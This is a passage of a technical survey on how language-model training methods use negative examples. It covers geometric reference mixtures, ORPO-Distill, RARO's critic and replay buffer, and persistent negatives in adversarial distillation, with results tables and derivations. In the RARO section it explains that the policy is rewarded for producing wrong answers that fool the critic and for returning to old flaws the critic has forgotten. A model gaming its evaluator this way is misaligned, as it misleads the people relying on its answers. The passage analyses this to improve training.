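This is a geometric mixture, which takes a weighted average of the two models' log-probabilities. In the running example, suppose the previous policy gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With $\alpha=0.95$, the value used in the reported experiments, the reference probabilities are about 0.58, 0.31 and 0.11. Values of $\alpha$ below 0.8 kept the model too close to its starting point to improve much.

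Such a light mixture barely changes where training would ideally stop. If the negatives come only from the previous policy and every round reaches its optimum, a policy that no longer changes satisfies

$$\pi\;\propto\;p_{\text{demo}}^{\,1/(1+c)}\;\pi_{\text{base}}^{\,c/(1+c)},\qquad c=\beta(1-\alpha).$$

At SPIN's usual $\beta$ of 0.1, $c$ is only 0.005, so this policy is almost exactly the demonstration distribution. If each round were trained to its optimum, the mixture would still overshoot, multiplying the error in the log-odds by −9.05 per round, compared with −9 for SPIN. Any benefit from the mixture must come from stopping well short of the optimum, as real training does.

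Alami and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on UltraChat demonstrations for three rounds, using the geometric reference in every round. The table compares the results of taking negatives from one past model and from two, on the same six-test leaderboard as the SPIN paper.

| Round | Average, one past model | Average, two past models | GSM8K, one | GSM8K, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.63 | 46.65 | 18.20 | 19.33 |
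| 2 | 46.57 | 47.19 | 17.66 | 20.39 |
| 3 | 46.69 | 47.60 | 18.12 | 21.23 |

The average rose in every round with two past models but hardly moved with one. In the first round, both versions could only draw negatives from the starting model, so their 1.1-point difference on GSM8K gives a rough idea of the noise. The third-round difference is larger, at 3.1 points, and accounts for more than half of the lead. Chen and colleagues left out this comparison when they mixed two rounds in SPIN. It supports mixing, though only on one small model.

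The evidence for the other changes is weaker, and Alami and colleagues report it as charts of chat scores by subject. The geometric reference seemed to help in humanities and science, and full fictitious play seemed to help in writing and science. However, fictitious play slightly lowered reasoning scores when used with the geometric reference. With so few rounds, averaging over all past models is also nearly the same as averaging over the last two.

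They also tried to draw the negatives from the geometric mixture itself, so that the negatives would match the reference. This is difficult because mixing the two models' probabilities one token at a time doesn't produce the right distribution over whole answers. They trained a separate sampler to approximate that distribution, and performance fell from the second round onward. Drawing from an ordinary average of past models is much simpler, since it only requires picking one at random and using its answer.

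### The initial student, the current student or both

Singh, Vaddina and Birru (2025), in *ORPO-Distill*, compared old, new and mixed negatives directly. A 7-billion-parameter InternLM model, the teacher, wrote several solutions to each question in five sets of science, medical, general-knowledge and mathematics questions. The positives were teacher solutions that reached the right answer, and the negatives were student solutions that reached a wrong one. This check removes most false negatives. The training loss adds a comparison to ordinary fine-tuning,

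$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y^+\mid x)}{\text{odds}(y^-\mid x)}\Big),$$

where the odds of an answer are its probability divided by one minus its probability. There is no reference policy.

The students trained for five passes over the data. One version used negatives from the initial student throughout, another used new negatives generated by the latest student after every pass, and a third took half its negatives from each source. The table gives average accuracy over the five sets.

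| Training | TinyLlama, 1.1B | InternLM, 1.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions | 37.6% | 48.7% |
| Negatives from the latest student | 39.0% | 50.5% |
| Negatives from the initial student | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Half from each | 43.2% | 55.8% |

The three kinds of negatives ranked in the same order on all five sets with both students, so the order is unlikely to be due to chance. The larger student with mixed negatives scored within four points of the teacher's 59.6%.

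Singh and colleagues suggest that the latest student's wrong solutions are closer to correct ones but less varied, and that adding the initial student's wrong solutions restores the variety. They didn't measure variety. Alternatively, a student already trained on the teacher's solutions may get only the hardest questions wrong, so its new negatives cover less of the material.

Before comparing students, they tested whether the teacher could supply the negatives. Accuracy was 41.7% on medical questions and 45.9% on science questions with the teacher's own wrong solutions, compared with 49.3% and 56.5% with the initial student's. The teacher's mistakes worked much worse even though they share the style of its correct solutions, which removes authorship as a cue. When a checker has already confirmed that the negatives are wrong, using the student's own mistakes seems to matter more than hiding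 who wrote them.

The poor result for the latest student's negatives seems to conflict with DITTO, where new answers helped even without replay, but the two tasks are very different. DITTO had a fixed reference policy that limited how far the model moved, and the model was learning a style that its initial answers mostly lacked. In ORPO-Distill, only the fine-tuning term held the student near its starting point, and an old wrong solution was still wrong five passes later. Singh and colleagues took their even split from earlier work and tried no other mixture, so the best proportion of old negatives is unknown even for these tasks.

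## Replaying old outputs to stop forgetting and cycling: RARO

DITTO and ORPO-Distill both worked better with some old negatives, although neither trains a separate discriminator. A discriminator that keeps learning also needs them because it can forget how to recognise flaws that the policy no longer shows. RARO (relativistic adversarial reasoning optimisation), a method from November 2025, uses a replay buffer to prevent this, and its developers also ran it without the buffer.

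### How two flaws can alternate

Suppose 1% of an expert's answers contain an invented statistic (flaw A) and 1% contain a confident but wrong explanation (flaw B). Half of the policy's answers contain A and 1% contain B. All other answers are good. A discriminator trained on these answers learns to penalize A, but there are too few examples of B for it to learn much about that flaw, so it may score answers with B about as highly as good ones. If answers with B are easier to write than good ones, the policy switches from A to B.

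Now half of the policy's answers contain B and only 1% contain A. The discriminator learns to penalize B, but very little of its new training data trains it to keep penalizing A. If it stops penalizing A, the policy can return to A and the cycle repeats.

The density ratio gives the ideal scores at each stage:

| Source of negatives | Flaw A | Flaw B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | −3.9 | 0 | 0.7 |
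| Second policy | 0 | −3.9 | 0.7 |
| Half from each | −3.2 | −3.2 | 0.7 |

Even a perfect discriminator stops penalizing flaw A once the policy stops producing it, because the only negatives in its ratio are the latest ones. It would still score answers with neither flaw higher. A real network can do worse, since training on flaw B may overwrite what it had learned about A. Mixing the first policy's answers into the negatives keeps the scores of answers with either flaw well below those of good answers.

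### Earlier uses in images and robotics

This problem also occurs in generative adversarial networks. In *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018) trained a generator to imitate points in eight clusters arranged in a circle. Its output bunched together and kept moving around the circle. At step 3,500, the discriminator classified the fake points from step 3,000 as real.

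In *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2018) measured the forgetting directly. They saved a generator's fake handwritten digits at regular intervals, then trained a discriminator on each batch in turn. After each new batch, the discriminator became much worse at recognising the previous one. To reduce this forgetting, they penalised changes to the parameters that had mattered most for earlier batches. They preferred this to replay, which requires storage and leaves less room for current samples.

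The replay buffer predates RARO. Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) used one in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* to train a network that makes computer-generated pictures of eyes look real. Half of each discriminator batch came from the current network and half from a buffer of its earlier pictures. They then trained a system on the refined pictures to estimate where a person is looking. Its average error was 7.8 degrees with the buffer and 12.2 without it. Training on the unrefined pictures gave an error of 11.2 degrees, so refining them without the buffer increased the error.

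Their justification was that a picture produced by the network is fake no matter when the network produced it. That label is correct about who produced the output, but an old answer from a language model may be as good as the expert's, and replaying it as a negative sample then repeats a wrong label.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) used replay for a different reason, to reduce the amount of new practice simulated robots needed to imitate an expert. Reusing old behaviour cut that practice by an average factor of 10. But the discriminator then compares the expert with a mixture of all past policies instead of the current one. Reweighting the old samples would correct this, though Kostrikov and colleagues found that training worked well without it. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) points out that without the correction, imitation is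 no longer guaranteed to succeed, especially when the stored samples are very different from the current policy's.

### One model in two roles

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025; ICML 2026) introduced RARO to teach reasoning from demonstrations that contain only final answers. Ordinary SFT can't directly teach the missing reasoning, because the probability of an answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it. RARO therefore learns a reward, starting from the same maximum-likelihood gradient as reward-learning fine-tuning.

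A single language model acts as both the policy and the discriminator, which the paper calls a critic. As the policy, it reasons about a question and then answers. As the critic, it reads the question, the expert's answer and one of the policy's answers, reasons about them, and either picks the better one or declares a tie. On the two mathematics tasks, the verdicts earn these rewards:

| Critic's verdict | Reward for the critic | Reward for the policy |
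|---|---|---|
| The expert's answer is better | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| The policy's answer is better | 0 | 1 |

A critic maximising its average reward should call a tie whenever it gives both answers less than a 55% chance of being the expert's. When both answers are the same correct number, it can't tell them apart, so it should call a tie, and the policy gets a reward of 0.6. This largely solves the problem of false negatives, because the critic can call a tie even though the original label still marks the expert's answer as better.

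However, the policy gets a higher reward when the critic prefers its wrong answer to the expert's than when the two tie. If a certain kind of wrong answer wins more than 60% of the time, its average reward is higher than that of a correct answer that always ties. The policy is therefore rewarded for finding wrong answers that fool the critic, and for returning to old ones if the critic forgets how to detect them.

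The replay buffer stores every past pair of expert and policy answers. Half of the critic's prompts come from the buffer and half from the current batch, the same split that Shrivastava and colleagues used. The critic judges each old pair again, while the policy trains only on its new answers. If pairs are drawn uniformly from the buffer, old flaws still gradually become rarer in training. A flaw that lasted ten steps would appear in about 5% of the critic's prompts at step 100, but only 0.5% at step 1,000.

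### Results on puzzles, mathematics and poetry

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks using Qwen2.5 models. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24, and the demonstrations are GPT-5's solutions. DeepMath is a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems. For poetry, the demonstrations were about 40,000 published poems. GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each one and later judged the policy's poems against the originals. The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and the win rate against the original poem for the third.

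| Task and model | Before | SFT | Iterative DPO | RARO | Reward from a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6% | 35.7% | 33.0% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4% | 39.0% | 34.2% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 36.9% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | n/a |

RARO nearly matched training with a verifier on Countdown, where checking an expression is easy, but fell about 9 points short with the 7B model on DeepMath, where judging an answer often means solving the problem. The best of the other methods without a verifier reached 49.3% there by rewarding reasoning that made the expert's answer more likely.

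Much of RARO's lead over SFT comes from having enough tokens to reason. The SFT model states its answer immediately, so a larger token limit doesn't help it. On Countdown, RARO scored 33.1% with a limit of 256 tokens, well below SFT, and roughly matched SFT at 512. It scored 54.4% with a limit of 2,048, and the same model reached 61.3% when allowed 4,096 at test time.

The critic also helped choose among the policy's own answers, although it had trained only on pairs that included an expert's answer. Using it to pick one of 16 answers through a knockout tournament raised the 7B model's DeepMath accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. PARED's discriminators helped much less with this, perhaps because a critic that works through a problem can spot errors that eight summary features don't capture. The original model also gained 6.6 points with the same selection settings, so training doesn't account for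 all of the critic's ability.

### Fresh negatives without replay

The iterative DPO runs also refreshed their negatives. They started from the SFT model, and in each of three rounds the latest model wrote one answer to every question, which DPO ranked below the expert's. The table above gives the best of the three rounds, which hides how often later rounds did worse:

| Task and model | SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
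|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 40.7% | 40.4% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 35.7% | 29.9% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.0% | 33.2% | 34.2% | 31.9% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 42.3% | 36.9% | 36.5% | 32.8% |

No round of DPO beat SFT on either mathematics task. False negatives may explain part of this. The SFT model solved about 40% of the Countdown test problems, so if it did as well on the training problems, about 40% of the first round's negatives were correct. Many puzzles have several solutions, and DPO would have trained the model to avoid every correct solution that differed from GPT-5's. RARO's critic can check both expressions and declare a tie.

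The poetry results were less consistent. GPT-5 also scored the poems from 0 to 100. The 1.5B model's average fell from 53.7 after SFT to 10.3 after the second round of DPO, while the 3B model's average rose from 57.4 to 69.8 by the third round, close to RARO's 71.9.

These results show that refreshing negatives isn't enough by itself, but they don't isolate the effect of replay. RARO also reasons before answering, uses a critic that can call ties, and refreshes its negatives at every step instead of three times.

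### Removing the buffer

An ablation on DeepMath with the 1.5B model tested replay directly. Removing the buffer lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 35.4%, the lowest result among five ablations. Without it, the model kept about half of RARO's improvement over the original model and did no better than SFT. The other four ablations each removed the critic's reasoning, the tie option, the pairwise comparison, or the sharing of one model between the two roles.

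The training curves show that without the buffer, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps. Eventually the critic called a tie on almost everything, which stopped the policy from improving. If every answer in a group gets a reward of 0.6, GRPO computes an advantage of zero for each of them. The critic gets stuck as well, because all of its verdicts get 0.55. The tie option normally makes training steadier, but here it gave the critic a safe verdict when it could no longer tell answers apart.

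Cai and colleagues attribute the swings to a policy that cycles through a fixed set of tricks. The pattern fits that explanation, but a reward curve can't show whether the critic had forgotten anything. A more direct test would be to run a critic from late in training on the policy's early answers, much as Liang and colleagues did with the digits.

The reported error of about 1.9 points reflects uncertainty from the choice of 635 test problems. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the 5.9-point difference would have a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the choice of problems probably doesn't explain it. But that standard error doesn't include variation between training runs, which was almost 7 points for SPIN on GSM8K. The ablation also doesn't show that the buffer matters more than RARO's other parts. Removing the tie option gave 38.6%, and the 3.2-point difference between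 the two ablations is only slightly more than one standard error.

The 35.4% score also comes from the checkpoint that did best on validation problems, which was probably saved before training broke down. If so, the final model may have been worse, and part of the 5.9-point drop comes from having fewer useful training steps. The drop might have been smaller if the full version had also stopped early.

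It is also unclear how the buffer helps, because the critic and the policy share weights. On DeepMath, the critic's loss had eight times the policy's weight and half of the critic's prompts were replayed, so old pairs carried roughly four ninths of the total loss weight. Judging a mathematics answer is practice at solving the problem, so replay may have improved the policy directly by training the shared model on a wider range of questions. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that policies themselves forget during reinforcement learning and that replay reduces this too. The ablation tested only one mixture, so it doesn't show that half is the right share. A test of replay at fixed compute came only later, in distillation.

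Other adversarial methods have run for longer without replay. Bou and colleagues ran their basic recipe for 4,000 steps on Countdown-Code, and with a 32-billion-parameter discriminator the policy became more accurate than one trained on the verifier. Their discriminator was a separate model, gave a probability instead of a verdict, and skipped most updates when it was already accurate enough. Any of these differences might reduce the need for a replay buffer. When they used replay, for grant abstracts, they also took the rewards from a slowly updated copy of the discriminator to keep the reward from changing abruptly.

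Replay didn't stabilize RARO on poetry either. The 7B model's policy and critic rewards kept oscillating, though its validation score rose overall. Cai and colleagues suggest that the critic may have been reacting to temporary quirks in the policy's writing, or that the task has several equally good styles. If the second explanation is right, replaying old answers can't determine which style the critic should prefer.

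## How much history to mix in: persistent negatives in distillation

RARO's critic and policy share weights, so removing its buffer couldn't isolate the effect of old negatives on the discriminator. In September 2026, Ma and colleagues at Meta AI published a test that changed only the discriminator's negatives. They reran Ye and colleagues' method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), with half the negatives still coming from the current student. The other half were answers the student had written over the last few steps, which they call persistent negatives.

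### A pool of recent answers

As in GAD, the trainer pairs each new student answer with GPT-5-Chat's answer to the same prompt. It now also adds each pair to a pool, which drops its oldest pairs when full. The discriminator trains on a batch that takes a fraction $\rho$ of its pairs at random from the pool and the rest from the current step.

Ordinary GAD is the case $\rho=0$, and Ma and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.5. Each pooled pair replaces a fresh one, so the discriminator trains on the same number of pairs, with the same number of updates, as in GAD. The student's update never uses the old answers.

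Each GPU's pool holds 4,096 pairs and receives 256 new ones per step, so it covers only the last 16 steps, about 2% of a 748-step run. RARO kept every pair, and VARL combines a store of recent answers with one that covers the whole run.

Suppose the student shows a flaw for ten steps and then stops. Immediately afterwards, about 31% of the discriminator's pairs come from those ten steps, but 16 steps later none do. Without its buffer, RARO's critic became unstable only after about 300 steps. If a GAD student took that long to return to an old flaw, the pool would no longer contain examples of it, so any benefit from a pool this short probably doesn't come from long-term memory.

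### How old answers change the reward

Let $\tau$ be the teacher's distribution over answers, $\pi$ the current student's and $h$ the pool's. The negatives now come from a mixture of $\pi$ and $h$, so the ideal reward is

$$r^*(x,y)=\log\tau(y\mid x)-\log\big((1-\rho)\,\pi(y\mid x)+\rho\,h(y\mid x)\big)+c(x).$$

Separating out GAD's ideal reward makes the effect of the pool easier to see:

$$r^*(x,y)=\log\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}-\log\Big(1-\rho+\rho\,\frac{h(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\Big)+c(x).$$

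The second term lowers the score of any answer that is more common in the pool than in the current student's output. The student now produces these answers less often than it used to, so the pool pushes it further in the direction it was already moving. This helps if the student was moving away from a flaw. The pool also limits how far the reward for such an answer can rise. As $\pi(y\mid x)$ approaches zero, GAD's ideal reward grows without limit, but the mixed reward can't exceed $\log(\tau/h)-\log\rho$, apart from the constant.

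In an example with two answers, Ma and colleagues show the ideal gap between the answers' rewards falling from 2.77 to 2.01 when old negatives are added. These values correspond to a teacher that gives the answers with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a student with 0.2 and 0.8, an evenly split pool, and $\rho=0.5$. The mixture contains the first answer 35% of the time, and

$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.2}-\log\frac{0.35}{0.65}\approx2.01.$$

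The student still gets a higher reward for the answer it should give more often. In a group containing only these two answers, GRPO would make the same update in both cases, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Mixing can change the update only when it changes the order or relative spacing of the rewards for several answers, or when it makes the discriminator's estimates less noisy.

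The following calculation isn't in their paper. Suppose the student improves until it matches the teacher exactly, while the pool stays evenly split. The mixture then contains the first answer 65% of the time, and the gap is

$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.2}-\log\frac{0.65}{0.35}\approx0.77.$$

With fresh negatives alone the gap would be zero and the student could stop. With the old ones, the reward still favors the first answer, so the student moves past the teacher. Ignoring the KL penalty, the reward becomes flat only when

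$$\pi=\tau+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,(\tau-h),$$

provided that this gives valid probabilities. For the same teacher, the student would settle at these shares of the first answer:

| Share of the batch from the pool | Pool gives it 50% of the time | Pool gives it 70% | Pool gives it 79% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 81% | 80% |
| 25% | 90% | 83% | 80% |
| 50% | 100% | 90% | 81% |

In the bottom-left case the formula gives 110%, so the reward favors the first answer even when the student never gives the other one. Using a large share of old negatives is therefore safe only if they come from students close to the current one.

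### What limits the overshoot

The pool in GAD changes during training. If the student stays at one distribution for 16 steps, the whole pool comes from that distribution, and the ideal reward is the same as with fresh negatives. For a student that has settled at 90%, the second answer then earns a higher reward, so the student moves back. The student and a refreshed pool can both stop changing only at the teacher's distribution.

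The student could swing back and forth on its way to matching the teacher. Suppose the student trains until the reward is flat before the trainer refills the pool with the student's answers. Each refill then multiplies the student's distance from the teacher by $-\rho/(1-\rho)$. At $\rho=0.5$, with the teacher at 80%, a pool at 70% sends the student to 90%, a pool at 90% sends it back to 70%, and the cycle never ends. The swings die out at smaller fractions and grow at larger ones. In practice, the student moves only a little between refreshes, and averaging over 16 recent students also damps the swings, so $\rho=0.5$ is more stable than this example suggests.

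The KL penalty has a much weaker effect. With the same evenly split pool, an evenly split reference policy and $\rho=0.5$, a student that maximised the raw reward minus the penalty would give the first answer 72% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 97% at $\beta=0.1$. At 0.001, the coefficient that Ma and colleagues used, it would do so essentially every time.

Stores that cover a whole run catch up more slowly. If the student's probability of giving the first answer rises steadily from 50% to 80% and then stays at 80% for as long again, the first answer makes up 72.5% of an even sample of its history. With half the negatives from that sample and half from the current student, the ideal gap is still 0.22. PARED keeps half of its discriminator's weight on the initial data throughout, so overshoot may be why its policy moved away from the demonstrations' features when it started from an SFT model.

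Using history can also change which model ends up matching the data. According to a theorem in *Fictitious GAN* (2018), if the generator and discriminator each play a best response to the other's past versions, the mixture of all past generators converges to the data distribution. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for the latest generator alone, but after distillation people want to use the latest student.

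One way to remove the bias is to add old answers to both sides. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) does this for agents in control tasks, mixing 10% stored experience into the expert's data as well as the learner's, so that the best policy still matches the expert. In distillation, it would mean labelling some old student answers as the teacher's. The ideal reward, up to a constant, would be

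$$\log\big((1-\rho)\tau+\rho h\big)-\log\big((1-\rho)\pi+\rho h\big),$$

which is zero for every answer when $\pi=\tau$. But consider a flaw that appears in half of the pool and in 1% of both the teacher's and the current student's answers. With $\rho=0.5$ on both sides, it scores 0, whereas adding the pool to the negatives alone gives it −3.2. The correction removes the overshoot and the memory of old flaws together, since both come from the same term.

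### What the theory establishes

The first of Ma and colleagues' two results about mixing begins with the discriminator's loss, which is a weighted average of its losses on fresh and pooled pairs. Neither can be negative, so

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mixed}}=(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fresh}}+\rho\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pool}}\;\ge\;\rho\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pool}}.$$

With $\rho=0.5$, a discriminator whose total loss is 0.2 has a loss of at most 0.4 on the pooled pairs, compared with 0.69 if it scored both answers in every pair equally. The discriminator therefore can't keep its total loss low while failing badly on recent answers. This bound doesn't guarantee that training will reach a low loss.

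They also prove that pooled pairs keep the loss from becoming flat. Apart from the constant that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves undetermined for each prompt, the curvature in every direction is at least $\rho$ times that of the loss on pooled pairs. This bound is positive if scores are bounded and the pooled comparisons link all the answers, directly or through other answers. A score that the fresh pairs barely determine can then still have a definite best value. However, the proof treats each possible answer's score as a separate number. A real discriminator computes all its scores with shared weights, and a pool of 4,096 pairs covers a tiny fraction of the possible answers.

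The second result concerns the error in the estimated reward, measured on the current student's answers after subtracting each prompt's average. The target is the ideal reward against the current student. Old negatives introduce a bias, $B$, because they come from the wrong distribution, but they may reduce the variance, the part of the error that changes with the training sample. If fresh negatives give an unbiased estimate and pooling lowers the variance by at least $\Delta$, then

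$$\text{MSE}_{\text{fresh}}-\text{MSE}_{\text{pool}}\;\ge\;\Delta-B^2,$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. Old negatives help when the saving in variance exceeds the squared bias.

This inequality gives the condition for a benefit, but it relies on an unproven reduction in variance. The two-answer example suggests how large that reduction would have to be. For a student that matches the teacher, the evenly split pool gives a squared bias of about 0.094. If the pool contains the first answer 79% of the time, the squared bias is only 0.00015, so even a very small reduction in variance would be worthwhile. This is the best theoretical argument for a short, constantly refreshed pool.

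A result from simpler imitation problems is consistent with this. Chen, Giammarino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* that a learner can reuse samples from its most recent policies without correction and still converge, as long as the number of policies grows more slowly than the square root of the number of training rounds. The square root of 748 is about 27, so a 16-step pool seems modest, though a condition on growth rates sets no limit for a single run. They also found that the benefit of more data outweighs the error from old samples.

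In the distillation experiment, though, the discriminator doesn't get more data. It skips half of the fresh pairs, and a stored pair is drawn from the pool an average of 0.5 times before it expires. Any reduction in variance must therefore come from something other than extra data.

One possible benefit of mixing in history is variety among prompts. If the trainer splits its 256 prompts evenly over eight GPUs, each GPU's 256 fresh pairs cover only 32 prompts, and each prompt's teacher answer appears eight times. Drawing 128 pairs from the pool adds more than 100 other prompts to the batch. *Right in the Right Way* gets variety without old answers by collecting one negative per prompt, picked at random from the policy's eight answers. A GAD run that did the same, with a batch of the same size, would help separate the benefit of history from that of variety.

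There is some evidence that variance isn't the whole explanation. When Cui and colleagues doubled the number of prompts per update in ordinary GAD, which should make each discriminator update less noisy, a 1B Llama student's score fell from 42.57 to 42.31. Doubling the number of answers per prompt gave 42.71. These results come from one small student, and larger batches also mean fewer updates per pass over the data.

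### Results at equal discriminator compute

Ma and colleagues trained two students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on answers from GPT-5-Chat. They had 192,014 answers, and their primary run used half of them for one pass of warm-up and two of adversarial training. Three judge models scored the students' answers on GAD's four test sets, where 50 again means parity. The table gives each judge's average over the four sets.

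| Student | Judge | Fine-tuning | GAD | Persistent negatives | Gain over GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 | 2.0 |

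The first gain looks 0.1 too small because of rounding. The gains are small, but GAD's lead over fine-tuning is often no larger. For the Qwen student, the pool's gain over GAD was bigger than GAD's gain over fine-tuning according to two of the three judges.

Persistent negatives did better in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, by 0.7 to 3.3 points. Ma and colleagues rightly don't count these as 24 independent tests, since the judges scored the same answers. A test set with only 80 questions also makes up a quarter of the average.

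For each student, they trained both methods with three random seeds, matching the warm-up checkpoint, data order and settings within each pair. This is better evidence than a single run of each. They plotted the gain for each seed under one judge, but the error bars are labelled as 95% intervals in the chart's heading and as one standard deviation in the caption. Neither would be very precise with three seeds.

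Judging noise is probably less important. When Cui and colleagues repeated the evaluation of a GAD student with five seeds, the standard deviation was 0.03 points. They also changed the spacing of the discriminator's scores, which beat GAD by an average of 1.4 to 1.7 points on four smaller students with the Qwen2.5-72B judge, so a gain of this size doesn't require changing the negatives. Changing the negatives and changing the score spacing affect different parts of training and might work well together.

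### A steadier discriminator

In the primary run, the pool reduced the drops in accuracy that GAD's discriminator showed on fresh pairs:

| | GAD | Persistent negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 89.4% | 90.3% |
| Standard deviation over training | 8.7 points | 6.8 points |
| Lowest accuracy | 41.4% | 46.1% |
| Checks below 50%, out of 748 | 6 | 1 |

A drop in accuracy below 50% matters because the student then trains on a reward that tends to favor the student's answers over the teacher's. But six such steps out of 748 are unlikely to explain the whole difference in final scores. Accuracy also depends on the student, since a student that resembles the teacher is harder to detect, and each discriminator here faced a different student.

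For a direct comparison of the rewards, both final discriminators scored the same eight answers to each of 128 held-out prompts. The average rank correlation was 0.80, so they put roughly four out of five pairs of answers in the same order. The discriminator trained with persistent negatives therefore ranked the answers differently, and GRPO's normalisation wouldn't remove that difference. But there was no comparison between two ordinary GAD discriminators trained with different seeds, whose rankings might differ just as much.

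### How large a fraction, and how old?

The published scores cover only $\rho=0$ and $\rho=0.5$, with one pool size, so they don't show that half is the best fraction or that 16 steps is the best age. They also don't include a pool that is filled once and never updated, where the formula predicts the most overshoot.

Ma and colleagues describe exploratory runs with other ways of choosing old pairs, but report no scores. One method favors recent pairs by reducing a pair's weight by 0.1% per step of age. In a 16-step pool, the oldest pair would still have 98% of the newest one's weight, so this is almost the same as choosing at random. The other method favors pairs that were hard for the discriminator when they entered the pool. It would replay answers that the discriminator had misclassified, but also student answers that were as good as the teacher's, whose labels are wrong.

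Singh and colleagues got their best results with the even split, which supports mixing in general. But their experiment used the initial student's answers and no discriminator, so it provides little evidence about how old a discriminator's negatives should be.

There is also evidence for using only old negatives. In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected one answer per prompt from the student before any fine-tuning and used these as the negatives throughout. They fine-tuned the student briefly on GPT-5-Chat's answers, then ran DPO with GPT-5-Chat's answers as the preferred ones. Across four students and four test sets, the method matched or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 cases, by 0.9 points on average. Training a 7B student took about 4 hours instead of 40 and used 27% less memory per GPU.

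They also tried replacing the negatives with the current student's answers partway through training:

| Negatives | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial student's answers throughout | 49.2 | 49.1 |
| New answers from step 100 | 48.5 | 48.1 |
| New answers from step 200 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| Another model family's initial answers | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Deliberately poor GPT-4o-mini answers | 47.7 | 46.9 |

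Chen, Wang and colleagues argue that a student's later answers are too close to the teacher's to be reliably worse. The later refresh did more damage even though it left less time to train on the new answers, which fits that argument. But a sudden change of data late in training could also do harm. They didn't test a mixture of old and new answers.

These results are consistent with the gain from a short pool. GAD needs a discriminator that can rank the current student's answers, and a frozen one failed within a few hundred steps. DPO has no separate discriminator to go out of date, and its fixed reference policy limits how far old negatives can push the student. GAD has not been tested with much older negatives, such as a small permanent share from the initial student, which might also help its discriminator.
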